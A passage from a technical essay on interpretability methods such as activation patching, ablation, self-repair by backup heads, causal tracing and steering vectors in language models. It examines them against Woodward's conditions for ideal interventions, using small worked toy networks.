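The remaining disagreement is about how to describe the network. The equations are consistent with two descriptions: the MLP takes no part in the task until the patch activates it, or it has two active routes whose effects cancel. Makelov and colleagues admit that nobody has a settled definition of the true mechanism, and that some heads, such as the negative name movers, do work against others. But they think it unlikely that almost every MLP along the way contains strong signals that cancel almost exactly. They also point out that the second description is attractive in the toy network partly because all three units belong to one layer. In GPT-2 small, the corresponding rotation would have to mix the MLP's neurons with the residual stream.

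Their description is the better guide to what the network has learned. The random-weights experiment shows that a direction like p exists whether or not the MLP has learned anything about the task, so finding one is no evidence that it has. Wu and colleagues are right that changing p changes the output, by exactly the amount measured by patching. A researcher can correctly report that effect, but it is a mistake to claim further that the MLP passes the name movers information about which name to avoid.

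### Patched activations that the network never produces

On ordinary inputs, the toy network's hidden layer always has the form (x, 0, x). Neither the patched activation (3, 2, 1) nor (1, 0, 5), which comes from patching h₃, has this form. Wu and colleagues' claim that interchange interventions stay within the natural range by construction is true of the patched coordinate, whose value comes from a real run, but not necessarily of the whole vector, which combines parts of two runs.

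Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) prove in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that if the natural activations for a class fill any shape other than a box with sides parallel to the coordinate axes, patching coordinates between enough pairs of them will produce an activation outside that shape. In a disc of radius r, for example, taking one coordinate from a point at the right edge and the other from a point at the top edge gives a point r√2 from the centre. They also measured three methods in practice: adding the difference between two averages, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and a version of distributed alignment search that learns how many directions to patch. All three produced activations that differed from natural ones more than natural ones differ among themselves.

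A difference δ is harmless to the next step of the computation if the weights W map it to zero, because then W(h + δ) = Wh. Grant and colleagues extend this to all the remaining layers together, counting a difference as harmless if it leaves the network's behaviour the same. They add that whether a difference is harmful depends on the claim being made. In their ICLR 2026 slides, they contrast finding "a" pathway that does something with finding "the" pathway that does it.

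In the toy network, the natural activation for x = 5 is (5, 0, 5), and the patched activation (3, 2, 1) differs from it by (−2, 2, −4). The output weights (0, 2, 1) turn this difference into 4 − 4 = 0, so it is harmless by the definition above. It is also harmless to the claim that the output matches an input of 5, but it invalidates a claim about which unit carried the input to the output. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that a difference may be harmless to a whole matrix multiplication but harmful to claims about its individual terms.

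They call a difference pernicious when it opens a hidden pathway, meaning a unit or direction that is inactive on all natural activations but affects behaviour after the edit. One of their constructed networks includes a unit that computes

max(0, h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

The network's natural activations are (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0) for class A, and (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1) for class B. One unit is 0 on all four. Subtracting the average for B from the average for A gives the steering vector (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to the first B activation gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), which raises that unit to 0.5 and makes the network answer A. The answer changes only through this unit, which takes no part in recognising natural A activations. Adding the vector to the second B activation also changes the answer to A, but through a unit that one of the natural A activations uses. So the same steering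 vector can act through a normally used unit on one input and through a normally inactive unit on another.

As a check, they moved the steered activation to the nearest mixture of natural A activations, and the network no longer answered A. They take this to confirm that the hidden unit was responsible. The check is weaker than it looks, because the nearest mixture is (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), the average of the two A activations, and this network does not classify that average as A.

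A hidden pathway can also go unnoticed until the context changes. In an extended version of the network, a later layer adds a number from the context, and a high enough number produces a third answer, C. After the edit, numbers between 0.75 and 1 produce C, which they never do with natural activations. A researcher who tested the edit only with lower numbers would miss this. Since nobody can test every context, Grant and colleagues recommend reporting any units that become active only after an edit.

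They also try to prevent the problem by adding a term to the training loss of distributed alignment search. For each patch, they collect natural activations in which the program's variables have the values the patch is supposed to produce. The new term, the counterfactual latent loss, penalises differences between the patched activation and the average of these. On artificial data with ten classes, they compared training on behaviour alone with training on the new term alone. Divergence, measured by the earth mover's distance (roughly how far the points in one cloud must move to match another), fell from 0.043 to 0.024, while accuracy hardly changed, from 98.1% to 97.7%. The directions trained with the new term also worked better on classes left out of training. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, they report that the term reduced divergence without lowering accuracy.

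Reducing divergence by 44% on artificial data leaves more than half of it, which may still be enough to activate a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot reliably tell pernicious differences from harmless ones, and that the penalty term applies to both.

Which version of the term a researcher uses also matters. The original version, used on the language model, compares whole activations. In the toy network, it would penalise (1, 1, 0)/√2, because patching along that direction produces (3, 2, 1), which is far from the natural (5, 0, 5). It would favour (1, 0, 1)/√2, which produces (5, 0, 5) exactly. The modified version, used on the artificial data, compares only the coordinates assigned to the program's variables. If x is the only variable and the search assigns it the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2, the patched coordinate already equals its natural value for x = 5. The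 modified term would then have nothing to correct, and the search could keep the direction that works through h₂.

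## Ablating a head whose work others take over

An ablation can activate parts of the network that are idle on ordinary prompts. When a researcher ablates an attention head, later components sometimes change their own outputs and restore much of what was lost. Researchers call this self-repair. The measured effect of the ablation is then small, and she may conclude that the head does little, even if it contributes most of the output in the unedited run.

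### Backup heads and the Hydra effect

An early example comes from GPT-2 small's indirect-object circuit, where backup name mover heads take over the copying when the regular name movers are ablated. Wang and colleagues point out that this makes the complete mechanism harder to find, because the components a researcher finds depend on what she has already ablated.

In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) observed the backups copying names on more general text, so the backups do more than replace ablated name movers. Giving the backups the residual stream that the name movers read was enough to make them copy names. Rushing and Nanda suggest that some earlier component writes a signal that a name is needed, and that the name movers usually respond to the signal and remove it before the backups can read it. If so, ablating the name movers leaves the signal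 for the backups to read.

Whole attention layers can also compensate for one another. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) studied a 7-billion-parameter version of Google DeepMind's language model Chinchilla. They used 1,209 prompts that call for a fact, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of", and measured each layer's importance for the model's top answer in two ways. The direct effect is how much the layer's own output adds to the answer's logit, which they calculated by multiplying that output by the model's final matrix. To find the total effect, they replaced the layer's output with its output on other prompts and measured how far the logit fell once the later layers had recomputed their outputs.

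For most prompts and layers, the total effect of an ablation was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because an ablation removes the layer's own contribution and may also disrupt later layers. In one example, ablating attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute much more to the answer. McGrath and colleagues named this the Hydra effect. The ablation also affected late MLPs, which lowered the logit of the top answer less than they did in the unedited run.

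Together, the two responses restored about 70% of the lost logit when the ablated layer was in the middle of the network. The linear relationship between a layer's direct effect and the compensation was strongest at layer 23 of 32, where it accounted for 92% of the variance. According to McGrath and colleagues, the researchers who discovered the backup heads had suspected that dropout was the cause, because this training method randomly switches off activations and so might lead a network to develop backups. Chinchilla showed self-repair despite being trained without dropout, so dropout can't be necessary, though it may still have contributed in GPT-2.

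### Total and direct causes

Self-repair may look like a violation of Woodward's conditions, because the edit changes other causes of the output. A network with one backup shows why it isn't:

A = u
B = max(0, u − A)
y = A + B

A copies the input, and B supplies whatever A leaves out. The table shows what happens at u = 1.

| Edit | A | B | y |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Set A to 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
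| Set A to 0 and hold B at 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Set A to 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Setting A to 0 changes B, which is a cause of y. But the edit affects B only through A, so every path from the edit to y passes through A. This satisfies I3, the no-other-route condition. M4, from Woodward's later version, also permits the change in B, because B lies on the path from A to y. The other conditions hold, as they do for any edit that overwrites an activation. The edit is therefore an ideal intervention on A, and it correctly shows that setting A to 0 makes no difference to y at u = 1.

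This result concerns A's total effect. Under Woodward's definitions in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, A is a total cause of y if some intervention on A changes y, and a direct cause if some intervention on A changes y while other interventions hold every other variable fixed at some value. A is a direct cause of y because setting it to 0 lowers y to 0 when B is held at 0. It is also a total cause, because setting it to 2 raises y to 2. Ablating A doesn't reveal this total effect because B can compensate for a decrease in A, though not for an increase. A null result from one ablation therefore shows only that setting the head to that replacement value has no total effect on the output for that input.

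Woodward's example is a gene with a backup. Gene complex G1 produces a trait, and G2 stays inactive as long as G1 works but produces the same trait if G1 fails. Inactivating G1 alone leaves the trait unchanged. A geneticist can find out what G1 does by first fixing G2 as inactive and then varying G1, and what G2 can do by inactivating G1 and then varying G2.

A researcher who wants to stop a behaviour by deleting a head needs the total effect, which shows whether the deletion will work. If she wants to explain how the unedited network reached its answer, she needs the direct effect, which is what the head contributed while the backups were idle. Woodward describes a similar approach to causes of particular events. One gunman shoots a victim dead, and a second would have done so if the first had not. The death doesn't depend on the first gunman's shot in the usual sense, but it does once we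 hold fixed the fact that the second gunman did not shoot.

### Backup and erasure

A head's direct effect can also exceed its total effect when no other component compensates for its ablation. Suppose a head adds 1 to a logit, and a later MLP reads the head's output and subtracts 0.7, as Chinchilla's late MLPs do to some extent. Ablating the head removes both contributions, so the logit falls by 0.3. The table compares this network with one in which a backup restores 70% of the head's contribution.

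| Later component | What it adds before the ablation | What it adds after | Logit before | Logit after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Backup | 0 | 0.7 | 1 | 0.7 |
| Eraser | −0.7 | 0 | 0.3 | 0 |

In both networks, ablating the head lowers its direct contribution by 1 and the logit by 0.3, so the usual measure of self-repair is 0.7. In the network with a backup, the head's whole contribution reaches the output before the edit, so the total effect understates it. In the network with an eraser, only 0.3 of the contribution survives before the edit, so the total effect better describes the head's effect on the output.

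To tell these cases apart, the researcher has to look at what the later component wrote before the ablation. McGrath and colleagues found that other attention layers provide a larger share of the compensation when the ablated layer is early. By layer 23, almost all of the compensation comes from MLPs that erase less. The 92% figure therefore comes from a layer whose work other components mostly do not take over.

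### Single heads and the final LayerNorm

Rushing and Nanda measured self-repair for single heads and on general text. In Pythia-1B, they ablated each head in turn, using resampled values, over 1 million tokens of The Pile, the dataset used to train the model. They define

self-repair = change in the correct token's logit − change in the head's direct effect

If a head normally adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit and ablating it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3.

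Many heads in later layers of Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama models showed self-repair on average, but the amount varied greatly from token to token. Sometimes the compensation exceeded the head's direct effect, so the model predicted the correct token better without the head. An average like McGrath and colleagues' 70% therefore poorly predicts the amount of self-repair on any single prompt.

Some of the compensation comes from the final LayerNorm, although it does no more than rescale the residual stream. Let S be the number by which LayerNorm divides the stream in the unedited run, and S′ the corresponding number after the ablation. If the ablated head is in the last layer and no other component responds, then

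new logit = (S/S′) × (old logit + change in direct effect)

and subtracting the old logit gives

change in logit = (S/S′ − 1) × old logit + (S/S′) × change in direct effect

Suppose the old logit is 12, the head contributes 0.5 of it, and S/S′ is 1.02. The logit then changes by 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27, so a 2% change in scale offsets nearly half of the head's contribution.

The divisor usually shrinks, probably because the output of a head that favours the correct token tends to point the same way as the rest of the stream, so removing it makes the stream shorter. Rushing and Nanda checked this for one head in Pythia-160M, on the 2% of tokens where the head contributed most. The divisor shrank on 90.66% of these tokens when they replaced the head's output with resampled values, on 98.75% when they used the mean, and on all of them when they used zero. For another head in the last layer, zero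 ablation sometimes raised the correct token's logit even though the head had favoured that token.

The amount of compensation also depends on the outcome the researcher measures. When S/S′ is 1.02, rescaling adds 0.24 to a logit of 12 but only about 0.07 to a logit difference of 3.56, GPT-2 small's average on the indirect-object task. Ablating a head may therefore seem to cause more self-repair when the outcome is a single large logit than when it is the difference between two names' logits.

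Rushing and Nanda estimate that LayerNorm offsets around 30% of a head's direct effect. They averaged over the tokens where each head contributed most and clipped each token's percentage to between 0 and 100, because a few extreme values would otherwise dominate the average. They acknowledge that, because of the clipping, the figure could partly mean that LayerNorm offsets more than the head's entire direct effect in 30% of cases. Elsewhere they describe the 30% as a share of self-repair, which is a different quantity. The figure is good evidence that LayerNorm's contribution is too large to ignore, but it is not precise.

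Individual neurons in the last MLP also compensate, often by erasing less. In Llama-7B, whose MLPs have 11,008 neurons each, the neuron that compensated most for one head offset 10% of that head's direct effect in over 40% of cases. The neurons involved vary from prompt to prompt. For one head in Pythia-160M, no neuron was among the ten largest contributors on more than 16% of the tokens examined.

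### Holding the other components fixed

To measure a head's direct effect, the researcher has to stop later components from responding to the change. Path patching does this by sending the new value only along chosen paths. To test the path from a head to the logits, she first runs the base and source prompts and saves the heads' outputs. She then reruns the base prompt, giving the chosen head its source output and holding every other head at its saved base output. Path patching let Wang and colleagues find the name movers despite the backups. In the small network, with u = 1 as the base and u = 0 as the source, path patching from A to y combines A's source value of 0 with B's saved base value of 0, so y is 0.

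Holding a component fixed is a further intervention, so each component a researcher holds fixed must be held in a way that also meets Woodward's conditions. Overwriting a later head's output with its saved value meets them in the same way as any other overwriting, provided that she compares runs on the same prompt. Woodward also requires the interventions to be independent of one another. This is easy to arrange because holding a component at its saved value changes nothing in an unedited run, so she can treat the component as held fixed in both the edited and unedited runs.

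The definition of a direct effect depends on what the researcher holds fixed. Wang and colleagues held the other heads fixed but let the MLPs respond, so their direct effects include any change in what the MLPs erase. McGrath and colleagues, like Rushing and Nanda, count only what the component itself adds to the logits. A head's direct effect could therefore be large by one definition and small by the other.

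Path patching can also show whether a later component passes on a signal or adjusts it. Heimersheim and Nanda compare two networks. In the first, A affects the output only through B. In the second, A affects the output directly, while B reads A and boosts or cancels the signal. Ordinary patching of A can't distinguish the two networks, but path patching can, because only the second has a direct path from A to the output.

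Rushing and Nanda recommend freezing LayerNorm during an ablation by dividing the edited stream by the S saved from the unedited run. In the example above, the logit then falls by the full 0.5. Freezing LayerNorm is an ideal intervention on the divisor, since the program computes it as a separate number that the researcher can overwrite. It doesn't intervene on the stream's standard deviation, which still changes when the head's output changes. In an unedited run the divisor always matches the standard deviation, so the network would never produce the frozen run by itself. Holding B at 0 has the same drawback, because no unedited run of the small network has u = 1 and y = 0.

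Even if path patching finds an effect at every step along a chain, the first component may have no total effect on the last. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates this with an example from the philosopher Ned Hall. A boulder rolls towards a hiker, which makes the hiker duck, and ducking saves the hiker's life. But the hiker would also have survived if the boulder had never moved. Similarly, in a chain from A to B to y, setting A to 0 may change B, and changing B may change y, even though setting A to 0 does not change y. Every arrow in a circuit diagram may therefore be correct, and a reader may still wrongly conclude from them that the first component affects the last.

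### Patching and ablation without self-repair

If patching a component changes the answer but ablating it doesn't, self-repair is an obvious explanation. Khemais (2026), in *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*, shows that the two can also disagree when no component responds to any other. In the simplest version of this theory, each component i adds a number αᵢ, multiplied by a constant βᵢ, to a score whose sign determines the answer. The two edits change the score on the base prompt by

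patching: βᵢ × (αᵢ on the source − αᵢ on the base)
ablation: −βᵢ × αᵢ on the base

Patching measures how much a component's contribution differs between the prompts, and ablation measures how large it is on the base prompt. Either quantity can be large when the other is small. Suppose two components each contribute −1 on the base prompt and +3 on the source prompt, so the scores are −2 and 6. Patching either component raises the base score to 2 and changes the answer. Ablating either one raises the score only to −1, which leaves the answer the same and makes the component look dispensable.

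The formulas for patching and ablation differ because the replacement values differ, as they do between zero and mean ablation. Khemais emphasises instead that patching changes one run of the network, while the ablations in the paper change the weights and therefore every run. Khemais proves, however, that removing a direction from a head's output weights deletes exactly one term from the head's output, and setting that term to zero in the activations would change the score by the same amount.

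A disagreement between patching and ablation therefore doesn't establish self-repair by itself. McGrath and colleagues have stronger evidence because they observed the later layers change their outputs. Khemais also notes that the assumption of independent components fails inside a single transformer layer, where the MLP's input includes the attention heads' output. In 39 ablation experiments on small transformers trained on an artificial task, the theory predicted the edited network less well as this interaction grew, with a rank correlation of −0.83. The first 14 experiments suggested a clean threshold for when the theory works, but it did not hold in the other 25.

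### Causes that single edits miss

Mueller classes backup heads as a case of pre-emption, in which one cause produces the effect and prevents another from doing so. In overdetermination, two causes are both active and each would be enough. Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle at the same moment, and it would have broken even if only one of them had thrown. A network can do the same:

A = u
B = u
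y = min(1, A + B)

At u = 1, both components and y are 1. Setting either component alone to 0 leaves y at 1, but setting both to 0 lowers y to 0. Path patching misses A's effect here because it holds B at its unedited value of 1, which keeps y at 1. A is still a direct cause of y by Woodward's definition, which allows the other variables to be held at any value, including B = 0.

The table shows which components each test would find in this network and in the earlier one with a backup.

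| Test | A with a backup B | A and B redundant |
|---|---|---|
| Ablate one component | Neither | Neither |
| Ablate one and hold the other at its unedited value | A | Neither |
| Ablate one after ablating the other | A and B | A and B |
| Copy one component from the run at u = 1 into the run at u = 0 | A | A and B |

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend the last of these tests for components that can each do the job alone, including backup heads. The test finds both redundant components, but it misses a silent backup, because B is 0 in both runs and copying it changes nothing. Mueller proposes widening the test by also injecting high activations into inactive components. Setting B to 1 at u = 0 does raise y to 1, although B never takes that value in an unedited run.

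Mueller writes that ordinary ablation finds a component that has a backup and misses only the backup. This is true when the backup compensates partially, as in the averages McGrath and colleagues report. When the backup compensates fully, as in the small network, ablating one component at a time misses both.

Ablating components in combination would avoid the problem, but the number of combinations grows quickly. GPT-2 small's 144 heads form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 groups of three. As a compromise, Mueller suggests greedy searches, which build up a set one component at a time. These can still miss redundant causes if no single ablation gives the search a place to start.

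It is unclear how often this matters in practice. Mueller acknowledges that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Mueller also notes that parallel components usually add to one another's effects, so ablating one still makes a measurable difference. Mueller proposes starting with toy models that have redundant causes built in, so researchers can check whether a search method finds those causes.

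## Patching from a second prompt that differs in other ways

A patch takes its value from another run of the network, and that value carries whatever information the patched vector contains about that run. A researcher may want to study one property, such as which landmark a prompt mentions, but the patch may also transfer any other difference between the two runs. I3, the no-other-route condition, concerns what else a patch changes, and I4, the independence condition, concerns how the researcher matches patched values with the prompts that receive them.

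### Independence in a network without chance

*Certified Interventional Fidelity* points out that, for a fixed prompt and a fixed edit, the network's state is a list of values, not a distribution. On a single prompt, every other cause of the output therefore has just one value. A constant can't correlate with anything, so I4 has nothing to exclude.

A causal claim about one prompt doesn't need a distribution, because Woodward defines an effect as the difference between two settings of X in the same circumstances. Friend (2021), in *Intervening on time derivatives*, similarly reads the theory as comparing the undisturbed values in a single system with a "one-shot" set of interventions. M3, from Woodward's later version, is harder to meet because it forbids any cause of I from affecting Y by a route that leaves out X. If a patch restores a value from an earlier run on the same prompt, the prompt's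 wording determines that value and also affects the output through the rest of the network, which violates M3 if it is read literally. The violation is harmless as long as the researcher compares runs with and without the patch on the same prompt, since both runs have the same wording.

I4 starts to matter when a researcher averages over prompts. Suppose y = a × b, where half the prompts have a = b = 1 and the other half have a = b = 3. Corrupting a prompt sets a to 0 and leaves b alone, so y falls to 0. If she restores each prompt's own value of a, y rises by 1 on the first half and by 9 on the second, or 5 on average. If she instead restores values of a drawn at random from the whole set, the average rise is 4, the mean of 1, 3, 3 and 9.

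Each of these changes is a correct effect on its own prompt. The averages differ by 1, the covariance of a and b, because a tends to be large on prompts where b is large. The figure of 5 correctly describes how much of the output the prompts' own values restore. But it overstates the effect those values would have on prompts in general, and the experiment fails I4 for that more general claim.

### Causal tracing

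Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced the best-known experiment of this kind, causal tracing, in the same paper as the ROME editing method. They wanted to know where GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalls facts. For a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", they ran the model three times:

- In the clean run, they saved all the activations and the probability of the right answer, "Seattle".
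- In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings (the starting vectors) of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle".
- In the restored run, they kept the same noise but overwrote one later activation with its value from the clean run.

They then calculated

total effect = P(clean) − P(corrupted)
indirect effect = P(restored) − P(corrupted)

where P is the probability of the right answer. The noise came from a normal distribution with three times the standard deviation of the model's embeddings, and they repeated the process with ten draws for each of 1,000 facts that the model knew. The noise lowered the average probability of the right answer from 27.0% to 8.47%. Restoring the residual stream at layer 15, at the last token of the subject, raised it by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had removed. (An appendix gives the restored probability as 15.0%,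 which would make the rise about 6.5 points.)

At the same token, restoring MLP outputs raised the probability by up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention outputs. Both figures come from restoring ten neighbouring layers at once, because restoring a single layer's MLP or attention output had almost no effect. The target variable is a set of ten vectors, so the result doesn't show what any one of them does.

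A restored residual stream vector also contains everything that earlier layers wrote at that position, so a large effect at layer 15 doesn't show that layer 15 computed anything important. Meng and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment while holding the MLP outputs at that token at their corrupted values. Restoring the lowest layers then lost its effect, but restoring higher layers still had one. Holding the attention outputs at their corrupted values didn't make a similar difference. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about a subject while the model processes its last token.

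One of the experiment's two edits adds noise to the embeddings. This is a soft intervention, since the original embedding remains as a term in the sum. It therefore fails I2, the switch condition, and some information about the subject survives. Heimersheim and Nanda warn that with slightly weaker noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model can still give the right answer. The noise does meet I4, because a random number generator produces it independently of the prompt.

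The restoration is a hard intervention on the chosen activation, and on any one prompt and noise draw it meets all four conditions. Across prompts, the restored value varies with the subject and with anything correlated with the subject in the dataset. For example, prompts about buildings may ask for a city more often than prompts about people. Like the 5 in the example above, the figures of 8.7 and 6.6 points are averages of the effect of restoring each prompt's own value.

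Many researchers divide the indirect effect by the total effect, but this ratio can be misleadingly large when the noise barely changes the answer's probability. If the clean, corrupted and restored probabilities are 0.12, 0.11 and 0.13, the ratio is 200%, although the noise lowered the probability by only one percentage point. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) excludes facts with a clean probability below 0.1 from one comparison for this reason. *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), which traces how a model's numerical estimates depend on the way a source presents itself, clips the most extreme 5% of values at each end.

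### Noise or a different name

The choice of corruption determines both the value that the patch replaces and the rest of the computation in which the patch acts. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared adding noise to the key tokens with replacing them with similar ones, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum". For factual recall in GPT-2 XL, they built 145 pairs of prompts in which both subjects had the same number of tokens. With noise, restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token gave a clear peak around layer 16, as Meng and colleagues had found. With token replacement, the peak nearly disappeared. Across window sizes, the peak was two to five times higher with noise.

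Noise doesn't always exaggerate peaks, since replacing tokens gave sharper ones on some arithmetic tasks in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the model's normal workings, but they don't claim that the results with noise are illusory.

Their evidence comes from GPT-2 small and the indirect-object task. They corrupted the second "John" and restored one attention head at a time, measuring the probability of the right name. When they replaced the token with "Mary", they found one of the three name movers and neither duplicate token head. When they used noise instead, they found no name movers and one duplicate token head. All these heads belong to the circuit that Wang and colleagues described. Noise also made one duplicate token head, 0.10, look harmful to performance, although it normally helps.

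On clean prompts, the name movers put 0.58 of their attention on the indirect object. Replacing the token switched the roles of the two names but preserved this pattern. With noise, the heads put 0.26 of their attention on one name and 0.21 on the other. Restoring the S-inhibition heads, which influence where the name movers attend, fully recovered the logit difference after a replacement but only about half of it after noise.

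In both versions, the restoration is an ideal intervention on the restored heads. The results differ because the rest of the network is in a different state and the patch replaces a different value. The corruptions themselves differ as interventions on which name occurs twice. Noise removes this information, but it fails I3 for that variable because it also spreads the name movers' attention, which separately affects the answer. A well-chosen replacement comes closer to changing only the repeated name.

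Zhang and Nanda recommend replacement wherever a suitable token exists. Heimersheim and Nanda agree, and say noise was little used by the time they wrote. Papers from 2026 still use it, though. Besides the two that combine it with adjusted averages, *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) applies it to models that send each token through only some of their MLPs.

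### What a pair of prompts has in common

According to Heimersheim and Nanda, the second prompt determines what a patch can detect. This also applies to the indirect-object task, where they list several ways to corrupt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", each of which traces a different property.

| Names in the second prompt | What the patch can trace |
|---|---|
| Alice and Bob … Alice | Which names occur |
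| John and Mary … Mary | The indirect object's name and its position |
| Mary and John … Mary | The indirect object's name, with its position unchanged |
| John and Mary … Alice | Whether any name occurs twice |

The second and third prompts both make "John" the right answer. John comes first in the second prompt, but the indirect object comes second in the original, so a patch from the second prompt may work through the name or the position. A researcher who describes the result as "where the model stores the name" would have a placebo problem, because the patch may act through position just as a treatment may act through patients' expectations. The third prompt removes that particular problem. Zhang and Nanda found that the choice of prompt matters even when the sentence keeps its form. When they corrupted the first "John" and "Mary" instead of the second "John", nearly all their methods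 found all three name movers.

The second prompt also affects which heads a given measure can detect. After Zhang and Nanda replaced the token, the average probability of the original answer was only 0.03. Restoring a head that works against that answer should lower its probability, but the average could fall by at most 0.03. As a result, they missed one of the two negative name movers when they measured probability, though they found it with the logit difference.

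*CRAFT* (2026), a study of medical models that process images and text, pairs each input containing a conflict with a conflict-free version that has the same image and question. It argues that copying activations from one version to the other prevents confounding. This is right if the target variable is a head's output, because overwriting that output cuts it off from its usual causes. If the target is the conflict itself, using the same image and question rules out differences in those two, but the patch can still copy the effects of anything else that changed along with the conflict. *CRAFT* applies the word "intervention" only to activations and makes no such claim about how the inputs arise.

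### Restoring a clean value and inserting a corrupted one

Patches can go in either direction between the same two prompts. Restoring puts a clean value into a corrupted run, as causal tracing does, while inserting puts a corrupted value into a clean run. Heimersheim and Nanda call these denoising and noising. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025), however, uses "causal tracing" for inserting.

Suppose two components, A and B, determine a third, C. Both A and B are 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run.

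| How C works | Restore A in the corrupted run | Insert the corrupted A in the clean run |
|---|---|---|
| C is 1 only if A and B are both 1 | C stays at 0 | C falls to 0 |
| C is 1 if either A or B is 1 | C rises to 1 | C stays at 1 |

All four edits are ideal interventions on A. They give different results because B is 0 when the researcher restores A and 1 when she inserts its corrupted value. Restoring A shows whether its clean value is enough to bring the behaviour back when everything else is corrupted. Inserting the corrupted value shows whether the behaviour needs A's clean value when everything else is intact, and a component may pass either test and fail the other.

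Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", where a neuron recognises the combination and raises the logit of "Prize". Inserting corrupted values one at a time shows that the head, the neuron and both words' embeddings are necessary. Restoring clean values one at a time identifies only the neuron, because restoring the head's output doesn't help while the embedding of "Peace" is corrupted, and restoring that embedding doesn't help while the head's output is corrupted. Restoring the neuron alone brings back the whole behaviour because its clean value already reflects the head's output. The neuron is "sufficient" in this sense even though other components are involved.

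### Where the model carries a fact and where an edit changes it

Meng and colleagues used causal tracing to choose the layers for ROME. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested this choice on 652 facts that GPT-J knew. For each fact, they measured the tracing effect at a layer and how much a ROME edit there raised the probability of a chosen false answer. If a fact is easiest to change where the model stores it, the two measurements should be positively correlated. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, where ROME usually edits GPT-J, and close to zero at most other layers. The layer edited accounted for 94.7% of the variation in ROME's success, and adding the tracing effect raised this only to 94.8%.

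ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing to explain. But this can't be the whole reason for the result, because they also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer accounted for 58.5% of the variation on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points.

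They conclude that tracing and editing answer different questions. In Woodward's terms, the two make different changes to the network in different circumstances. Tracing restores the value that an activation normally has, in a network whose other activations are corrupted. ROME makes an MLP write a new value, in a network that is otherwise intact. The first bears on where the network carries the fact, and the second on where a new value can override it. (As Makelov and colleagues showed, an MLP can write a new answer even if it normally contributes nothing to that fact.)

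A result from Hase and colleagues supports this reading. The link between tracing and editing was strongest when the edit had to make the model answer correctly despite noise on the prompt's subject, which made the two experiments' circumstances similar. They too attribute the link to the noisy input. But even here tracing added only about 3 points, so matching the circumstances explains little of the gap. The optimised value that an editor writes still differs from the value that tracing restores.

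### Confounded prompts and a second route

When a researcher computes a steering vector from two groups of prompts, differences between the groups become part of the edit. Suppose a network's activation is (c, l), where c is 1 if a prompt expresses some concept and 0 if it doesn't, and l is the prompt's length. The output is y = 3l, so c has no effect. In her data, the prompts that express the concept are also longer, with an average activation of (1, 5) compared with (0, 4) for the rest. Subtracting the second average from the first gives the steering vector (1, 1).

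| Added to a prompt at (0, 4) | Activation | y |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (0, 4) | 12 |
| (1, 1), the steering vector | (1, 5) | 15 |
| (1, 0), its concept part | (1, 4) | 12 |
| (0, 1), its length part | (0, 5) | 15 |

The vector raises y by 3 on every prompt, and she may conclude that the concept raises y. Her experiment satisfies I4 with respect to prompt length, because she adds the same vector to every prompt, whatever its original length, and compares each edited run with an unedited one. The problem began with a correlation in the data, but that correlation affected only how she computed the vector.

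The edit fails I3 for the concept because it changes the recorded length, which changes y. As in the placebo case, I4 then fails too if we read it literally, and randomly choosing which runs to edit would not help. She has to change the vector. For instance, using prompts of equal average length gives (1, 0). Partly balancing the lengths helps in proportion. If the groups differed in average length by 0.2, the vector would be (1, 0.2) and would raise y by 0.6.

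Balancing a property in the data may not be enough in a real model. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, computed steering vectors for 40 datasets in Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat. Each prompt asked a question with two options, "A" and "B", one of which expressed the trait they wanted to steer. They recorded the activation at each option's token and averaged the differences between the two. To keep the vectors from encoding "A" instead of the trait, they randomised which letter expressed the trait.

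If the effects of the trait and the answer letter add, having each letter express the trait equally often should cancel the letter's effect. Let k be the part of the difference due to the trait and t the part due to choosing "A" over "B". The difference is k + t when "A" expresses the trait and k − t when "B" does, so the average over equal numbers of each is k.

Tan and colleagues then added multiples of each vector, from −1.5 to 1.5, and measured the slope of the logit difference between the two answers. On several datasets, the reversed effects mentioned earlier occurred for almost half the prompts. The slope also depended on which letter expressed the trait, even though the letters were balanced. "B" was easier to steer towards on a dataset about accepting correction, and "A" on one about self-awareness as a language model. Datasets with yes-or-no answers showed a similar bias. These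 biases explained much of the variation on some datasets and little on others.

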